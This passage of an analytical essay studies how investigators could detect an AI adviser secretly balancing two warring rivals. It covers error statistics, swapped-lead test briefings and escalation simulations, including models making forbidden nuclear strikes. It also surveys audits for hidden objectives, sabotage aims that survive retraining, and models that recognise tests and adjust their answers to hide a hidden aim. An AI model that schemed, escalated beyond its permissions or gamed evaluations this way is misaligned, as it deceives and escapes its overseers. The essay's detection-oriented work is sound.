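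Strategic advice often depends on forecasts, and language models make similar errors in forecasting too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for typical human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. Two forecasters who always said 50% would have perfectly correlated errors. The human range comes from earlier research, so the comparison is rough.

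### Fifty shared mistakes

Suppose the advisers to two rivals were both wrong on 50 decisions and made the same wrong recommendation on 40 of them. If the chance of a match is p, the expected number of matches is 50p, with a standard error of √(50p(1 − p)). The table compares the 40 matches with four possible baselines.

| Baseline chance of a match | Expected matches | Standard error | Excess, in standard errors |
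|---|---|---|---|
| 33%: all wrong options equally tempting | 16.7 | 3.3 | 7.0 |
| 60%: average pair in Kim and colleagues' four-option test | 30.0 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| 74%: two unusually accurate models in that test | 36.9 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| 87%: Colombian law test | 43.5 | 2.4 | None |

The same 40 matches look like overwhelming evidence of a common cause under the first baseline and like no evidence under the last. The 74% figure is the estimate from Kim and colleagues' regression for two models from different companies that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average. It may be a better guide than 60%, since governments would presumably buy good models.

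The 87% figure may be too high for comparing two advisers, because it could mean that 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the most popular wrong option. If the other 13% all chose the same alternative, two of these models picked at random would match only about 77% of the time. The expected number of matches would then be 38.7, which still leaves no meaningful excess.

The standard errors are also valid only if the 50 decisions are independent. In a war, one false belief about the enemy's ammunition could cause both advisers to make the same mistake week after week. If the matches on any two decisions had a correlation of 0.1, the excess over the 60% baseline would be 1.2 standard errors instead of 2.9.

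### Measuring the right baseline

The right baseline is how often these two advisers would make the same mistake on these decisions if nobody were coordinating them. The 33% figure is too low because some wrong options are more tempting than others. The 60% and 87% figures allow for this, but they come from exam questions. A battle plan can go wrong in far more than three ways, which should make exact matches rarer. But a grader who puts every failed attack under "overconfidence" will find many matches, so the investigator has to define what counts as the same mistake before looking at the records and use the same definition for the baseline.

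If the rivals use different models, the investigator can measure the baseline by giving both sides' briefings to, say, 20 unrelated models. For each of the 50 decisions, she takes the models that got it wrong and works out how often two of them chose the same wrong option. The sum of these 50 rates is the expected number of matches.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used a similar method with 38 models. For each pair, they estimated from the other 36 how strongly each question drew models to the same wrong answer. The average pair still agreed more than expected, by about 0.14 on a scale like CAPA's. An investigator who treated any excess as suspicious would therefore accuse many ordinary pairs. A safer test would count the matches for every pair of the unrelated models and check whether the rivals' advisers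 have unusually many.

Part of that excess may come from questions that are hard for everyone. In one test in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), all 32 models disagreed with the human answer on 38 items. If their errors were independent, the expected number would be far below one. According to the paper, differences in difficulty can cause this clustering, so the clustering does not establish a shared source of error. Looking only at decisions that both advisers got wrong, as in the example, removes much of this problem.

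If both rivals use the same model, other models are the wrong comparison, because a model can repeat its own mistakes very reliably. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) asked GPT-4o nine questions 1,200 times each, without the passages that contained the answers. On three of them, it chose the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed results from 53 people who wrote their own prompts for a set of difficult science questions. On 28% of the questions, each person who asked GPT-4.1 got the same wrong answer in at least 80% of 50 tries.

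The baseline should then come from the same model's advice to unrelated clients with similar problems, such as two armies that are not fighting each other. If their joint mistakes also match 80% of the time, the rivals' 40 matches are ordinary. This is like comparing the Soviet chess players' games abroad with those in their national championships. The baseline also needs plenty of data. If the unrelated clients had only 50 joint mistakes, 60% of which matched, the rivals' excess would be 2.2 standard errors instead of 2.9.

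The clients should also present their options in a similar way. Ding put the answers to 48 questions in three different orders, and GPT-4.1 preferred the same answer in all three for only 56% of the questions. Two armies that used the same form for their briefings might get more matching mistakes than two that each wrote briefings in their own way.

Some matching mistakes may be grading errors. Bradley found seven exam questions on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same answer and were marked wrong. On six of the questions, the answer key was wrong or more than one option was correct. Similarly, two advisers might both recommend a sensible attack that fails because of a freak storm. A grader who looked only at the result would count this as a matching mistake, so graders should judge advice using only the information that the advisers had at the time.

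### Identical and complementary errors

Advisers might make the same mistakes because they share a false source of information or the same underlying model, so even a clear excess of matching mistakes would not show that an AI was manipulating the contest. Kim and colleagues found that two products from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the roughly 3,100 questions that both got wrong. They knew of no publicly stated link between the two, but a shared underlying model would explain the result. Two rivals would want to know if they were unwittingly using the same model, because that model could balance their contest.

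Identical errors can prolong a war, much as they can keep prices high, but a secret balancer would have limited use for them because they do not help the side that is behind. A balancer would do better if each adviser erred mainly when its own side was ahead.

Suppose each adviser makes 200 decisions, and each side is ahead for half of them. Honest advisers are wrong 20% of the time whatever the score. A balancer makes the leader's adviser wrong 30% of the time and the trailing side's adviser 10% of the time. If the two advisers' errors are otherwise independent, the expected results are as follows.

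| | Honest advisers | Secret balancer |
|---|---|---|
| Total errors by each adviser | 40 | 40 |
| Both advisers wrong | 8 | 6 |
| Only the leader's adviser wrong | 32 | 54 |
| Only the trailing side's adviser wrong | 32 | 14 |

Neither adviser makes more mistakes in total than an honest one would, and they are wrong together slightly less often. An investigator looking for matching mistakes would find nothing suspicious. A general similarity score would hardly change either. For example, a simpler version of CAPA that uses only whether each answer is right or wrong would fall from zero to −0.06.

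The investigator can detect the balancer only by sorting the errors by which side was ahead. McNemar's test, which Manrique and colleagues used to compare the accuracy of their models, ignores decisions on which both advisers were right or both were wrong and checks whether the rest split evenly. In the example they split 54 to 14, nearly five standard errors from an even split. By the formula given earlier, a test with a 5% false alarm rate and 80% power needs about 18 decisions on which only one adviser was wrong, or about 53 decisions in total. If the balancer changed the error rates only to 22% and 18%, the test would need about 1,240 decisions.

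From its own records, each rival would see its adviser make 30 errors in 100 decisions when the rival is ahead and 10 in 100 when it is behind. That difference is too large to be chance, but the rival would need the enemy's records to tell whether the adviser is balancing the contest or is secretly loyal to the enemy.

Each side might also face harder questions when it is ahead. Checking how unrelated models judge the same questions, as suggested in the basketball section, would help rule this out.

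Identical advice can also produce complementary errors. A reckless but honest model might tell both sides to gamble on a surprise attack. That can be good advice for the losing side, which may have little chance otherwise, and bad advice for the winning side. Comparing the model with unrelated ones might not reveal the cause, since they could be more cautious. A better check would be the model's advice to clients without an opponent, such as a rescue service deciding whether to cross a flooded river. A reckless model should recommend too many risks there as well, while a balancer would have no lead to correct.

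## Experiments on the advice language models give in conflicts

A rival that has only its own adviser's recommendations can still check whether they always favour fighting on. To judge whether such a pattern is suspicious, an investigator must know what models recommend when nobody has given them a hidden aim. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which models run a country during a simulated crisis.

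### Models in charge of a crisis

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had language models make decisions for several nations in simulations that began in peacetime, after an invasion or after a cyberattack. All five models escalated at first, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). Peaceful actions were more common than escalation, but most of the models occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions. In 2025, Xu and colleagues reported similar results for 12 newer models, including nuclear strikes that a supervisor had forbidden.

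Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, simulated 21 nuclear crises in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played rival leaders. On each turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. Both sides moved simultaneously, and a large enough lead in territory ended the game.

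Over 329 turns, no model surrendered or chose any of the seven lesser concessions, the smallest of which was a symbolic gesture of restraint. The mildest action any model took was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which made up about 7% of choices. Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of the games. That count appears to include threats against cities, which rank above tactical strikes on his scale, so actual use may have been somewhat less common.

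The models differed, and deadlines changed their behaviour. The wins in the table exclude three games in which a model played itself.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games in which it reached the tactical nuclear level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% |

GPT-5.2 typically went no further than moving nuclear weapons forward in games without a deadline, but it typically threatened to destroy cities when there was one. In one 12-turn game, Claude was close to a winning lead on turn 11 when GPT-5.2 made such a threat and won outright. GPT-5.2 had gambled when it had little left to lose, but someone who saw only the score might suspect that it had received secret help.

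Although the models refused to concede, every game had a winner, and most ended before the time limit. The slowest game between two copies of the same model was GPT-5.2's, which lasted the full 40 turns because both sides were cautious, and neither used a nuclear weapon. Claude's game against itself lasted seven turns. A long contest might therefore mean only that both rivals have the same careful adviser.

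Newer models looked much less warlike in a different experiment. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, to imagine leading a country that was considering a full-scale war. He varied five facts, such as the chance of success and the number of civilian victims. The models' willingness to start the war averaged 21 on a scale from 0 to 100. The chance of success had the largest effect on the answer for 17 of the 20 models.

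The way a client phrases a request also affects the answer. In *Can AI Make Conflicts Worse?*, Kryshtal (2026) tested nine model configurations in 90 conversations each about real conflicts. A model failed if, for example, it presented genocide denial as a valid side of a debate or gave an analysis that would mislead decision-makers. The study did not test whether models recommended escalation. Failure rates ranged from 6% for GPT-5.4-mini to 47% for Grok 4. When users pressed for a "balanced" treatment of documented atrocities, five of the nine configurations failed 80 to 100% of the time.

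Each of those last figures rests on about 15 conversations, and Claude Sonnet 4, which scored them, was also one of the models tested. Still, the rise was too large to be chance, with GPT-4o-mini going from 13% to 100%. If models adapt their advice this much to what a user seems to want, a general staff that asks for reasons to continue a war may get them from an honest AI adviser. An investigator should therefore read the questions as well as the answers.

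### Problems with the simulations

Payne's scenarios strongly discouraged concessions. In one, Payne told the models that backing down would make allies defect, and in another, that failing to strike first meant certain destruction. The rules also gave territory to whichever side escalated further. Never backing down may therefore have been a sensible response to the game.

Payne considers a related objection, that the Cold War-style scenarios led the models to imitate history. He replies that each model played both sides and that the three behaved very differently in the same situations. This is a reasonable answer, but it doesn't address the scoring rule, which applied in every game and might explain the one thing all three models had in common.

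The sample is also small. If deadlines made no difference, chance alone would split GPT-5.2's wins at least this unevenly between games with and without deadlines about 6% of the time, and the same is true of Claude's. The change in how far GPT-5.2 escalated is more convincing than the change in its wins. But as Payne points out, the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not be the only cause.

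All of these models played leaders, whereas a real adviser usually answers a narrower question and an officer or minister decides what to do with the answer. A model that would order a nuclear strike in a game might still list the objections to one if a minister asked for advice. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) adds that Payne ran every game in English and asks whether another language might strengthen restraint.

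Knowing what people do in the same position would also help, since human advisers may urge their side to fight on too. In 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a US-China crisis scenario and found that the models could be more aggressive and that changes in the scenario affected them considerably. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) gave six models the same briefings and lists of actions as business students in four simulations. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) compared eight models' choices with those of governments in territorial disputes between 1945 and 2015. Comparisons like these could show whether an AI adviser's advice would be unusual from a person as well as from a model.

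### How little advice to fight on proves

In crises like Payne's, an adviser's refusal to give ground would be only weak evidence that it was a secret balancer. None of the 42 players in his 21 games made a concession. If models conceded something in 7% of such games, 42 players in a row would make no concession about 5% of the time, so the true rate is probably no higher than 7%. If a secret balancer never conceded, a game without concessions would be at most about 1.08 times as likely with a balancer as with an ordinary model. Ten independent games without concessions would then at most roughly double the odds that the adviser was a balancer.

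The ratio could be much higher in other cases. Chupilkin's models tended not to recommend starting a war, so a model that kept recommending war on the same facts would stand out. But starting a war is different from continuing one, and neither experiment shows how often an ordinary model would advise a real government to accept a poor settlement. The investigator has to measure that rate for the model in question, using clients with similar problems and no connection to the war.

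Learning that both sides had received the same advice, as Washington and Beijing do in *AI 2027*, would add little evidence of balancing, because a generally hawkish model would also advise both to fight on. Using commercial models as the baseline is also risky. Nobody has shown or ruled out that they have hidden aims, and if many of them were balancers, balancing would look normal.

### Changing only who is ahead

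In a better test, the investigator gives the model the same decision several times and changes one fact at a time. She writes a briefing about a possible attack, listing the troops, supplies and terrain, and makes four versions of it. The country asking for advice is either A or B, and it has either won or lost most of the earlier battles. Those battles happened elsewhere and did not affect the forces in the briefing, so the attack is equally likely to succeed in all four versions.

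If the attack is clearly a good idea, three kinds of adviser should respond as follows.

| | The country asking is ahead | The country asking is behind |
|---|---|---|
| **Country A asks** | Hawk: attack<br>Favours A: attack<br>Balancer: hold back | Hawk: attack<br>Favours A: attack<br>Balancer: attack |
| **Country B asks** | Hawk: attack<br>Favours A: hold back<br>Balancer: hold back | Hawk: attack<br>Favours A: hold back<br>Balancer: attack |

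Of the three, only the balancer changes its advice when the lead changes. But an honest adviser would give the same answers as the hawk here, so the test should also include attacks that are clearly a bad idea. An honest adviser would recommend these attacks to nobody, while a hawk would recommend them to everybody. A balancer might recommend them to the leader, whose losses would even up the contest, and someone who looked only for advice to hold back would miss this.

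Real models may combine these tendencies. Suppose a model recommends the good attacks to country A 80% of the time when A is ahead and 90% when A is behind, and to country B 60% when B is ahead and 70% when B is behind. Overall, it recommends attacking in 75% of cases. It favours A by 20 percentage points (85% against 65%) and the trailing side by 10 (80% against 70%). The four separate figures are also worth keeping, because an adviser secretly loyal to B might sabotage A only when A was ahead, which would lower just one of them.

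Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) ran the name-swapping part of this test in *Poli-Bias*. They gave seven models 5,600 pairs of prompts about violations of international law, in which only the names of the aggressor and the victim were swapped. A judge model scored each pair of answers from 0 to 15 for unequal treatment. All seven models treated countries in conflict or political tension less evenly than fictional or uncontested ones. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) similarly ran the same air conflict in three regions, but neither study varied which side was ahead.

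Models often give different answers for trivial reasons, so Abboud and colleagues also measured the effect of rewording the opening sentence without changing the countries. Rewording alone produced substantial differences, and swapping the countries' names added 1.24 points for countries in conflict or tension and 0.57 for the others. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) scores this kind of inconsistency in military advice. An investigator looking for balancing would need the same check, or might mistake ordinary variation for a response to which rival is ahead.

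Familiar names can also lead a model to reject the scenario for only one of the two countries. Qwen3.5-122B, one of the models tested, did this in 22% of the pairs about conflict or tension, for instance by calling the events factually wrong. Fictional countries avoid this problem, but a balancer might help only the rivals it serves, so it would be sensible to run the test with both real and invented names.

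An honest adviser may also treat a leader and a loser differently, because a gamble may make sense only for the losing side, as in GPT-5.2's late escalations. The investigator can allow for this by asking for the attack's chance of success as well as a recommendation. The loser might reasonably accept worse odds than the leader, but the odds are the same in every version. If a model gave the leader a lower estimate for a good attack, that would be harder to explain as honest advice.

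Even then, the model may treat past victories as a sign of better generals or higher morale. Since a greater chance of success made the models in Chupilkin's study more willing to fight, ordinary models might encourage the leading side more than the trailing side, which is the opposite of balancing. Near a deadline, they might encourage the trailing side more. The investigator should therefore give the same briefings to unrelated models and check whether the suspected model favours the trailing side more than they do.

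The test needs many answers, but researchers can collect them without a real battle. If a model recommends an attack 50% of the time to the leader and 60% of the time to the trailing side, about 300 independent answers for each side would be enough to detect the difference with a 5% false alarm rate and 80% power. Detecting a difference of two percentage points would take about 7,700 for each side. The answers should come from many different briefings, since repeating one briefing shows only how the model handles that case.

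A rival can run this test on its own adviser without the enemy's records. That makes it more practical than sorting past mistakes by which side was ahead, which requires both sides' briefings to tell a balancer from a traitor. If two separate systems are colluding, though, each rival can test only its own.

### Searching for planted aims

A test of advice shows what a model does but not why. To study whether auditors can discover a model's aim, Marks and colleagues, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scores a model's answers during training. They then asked four teams who did not know about this aim to investigate the model. The three teams that could inspect the model's internal workings and training data found the hidden aim. The fourth team, which could only send the model questions and read its answers, did not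 find it.

Anthropic later gave the same problem to AI agents, as described in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025). A single agent found the aim in 13% of attempts, and combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. If a method finds 42% of hidden aims, finding nothing lowers the odds that one exists by at most 42%.

A government that rents access to a commercial model is in much the same position as the team that failed. A government that runs an open model on its own machines can inspect the model's internal workings but usually won't have the training data, while the developer has both.

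These results are encouraging but limited. If all teams had the same chance of success, three successes in four would be consistent with a chance anywhere from about 19% to 99%. All four teams also examined the same model, which did have a hidden aim, so the exercise didn't measure how often they would wrongly report one in a model without it. The planted aim affected answers to everyday questions, but a balancer's aim might affect answers only when two rivals were in a contest, so auditors who never asked about such a contest could miss it.

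Training a model to behave better may hide an aim without removing it. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure genuine AI alignment* describes an experiment in which OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research gave a model the secret goal of sabotaging a hypothetical "GPT-5". Later training suppressed the sabotage, but prompts designed to provoke it brought it back. A government that found an AI secretly balancing rivals and had it retrained would need to search again, using prompts designed to provoke the balancing.

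### Models that suspect a test

The main weakness of both the advice test and the audits is that models often identify them as possible tests. OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared six models' behavior in a safety test and in similar real programming work, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models' written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 57 to 84% of the test cases and 5 to 24% of the real ones.

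All six models did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points, although one would expect a model that suspects a test to behave better. The test measured whether they respected warnings. Models succeeded 61% of the time when they guessed this, but 23% of the time when they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match the test cases to real ones only roughly. Still, the result suggests that a model's guess about the purpose of a test can matter more than whether it notices the test.

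In the test for balancing, a model that guesses what the investigator is looking for could change its answers in a way that hides balancing. If it thought she was looking for favouritism, it might give every country the same answer, and if it thought she was looking for aggression, it might tell them all to hold back.

Chupilkin's main experiment shows how easily the second reaction occurs. When he added one sentence telling the models that they were being tested for alignment with human values, all 20 became less willing to start a war, by an average of 13 points out of 100. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's score fell from 27 to almost zero, which leaves little room for its answers to depend on who is ahead. The chance of success also had less influence on the models' answers, even after Chupilkin allowed for the narrower range of scores. A balancer that reacted this way would appear to respond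 less to the state of the war than it normally does.

The models weren't necessarily deceiving anyone, but if an adviser recognised the test, a clean result is weak evidence of how it would act when it isn't being tested. Besides what models write about recognising tests, there is experimental evidence that recognition changes their behaviour. The Decoder reports that in a joint study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, removing thoughts about being tested from a model's reasoning increased its covert actions, and adding such thoughts reduced them.

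Developers find the problem hard to measure. In its 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic says models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. When the company examined the internal workings of Claude Mythos 5.2 during its audits, it judged that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post by cheema (2026), reports these figures and criticises Anthropic for barely estimating whether this awareness made the model's behaviour look better or worse.

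*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that several properties that let overseers catch a misbehaving AI are weakening. Some are weakening faster than the institute expected, according to the abstract of the full report, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026).

Realistic briefings would help. OpenAI found that its models notice invented data and inconsistent responses from simulated tools, even in scenarios built from real conversations. A written request for advice may be easier to fake, because it needs no simulated tools. The investigator could take a real briefing and change only the account of earlier battles. Swapping the countries is riskier, because an adviser installed in one army's headquarters has an obvious reason to suspect a request from the enemy's.

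She could also add Chupilkin's sentence to half of the briefings. If the model helped the trailing side only when the briefing didn't mention a test, that would be a reason to investigate further. Ordinary models change their answers too, so she would have to compare the size of this model's change with theirs. The safest evidence comes from advice the model gave in real use, when there was less to indicate a test, but she can't hold everything except the lead constant in those cases.
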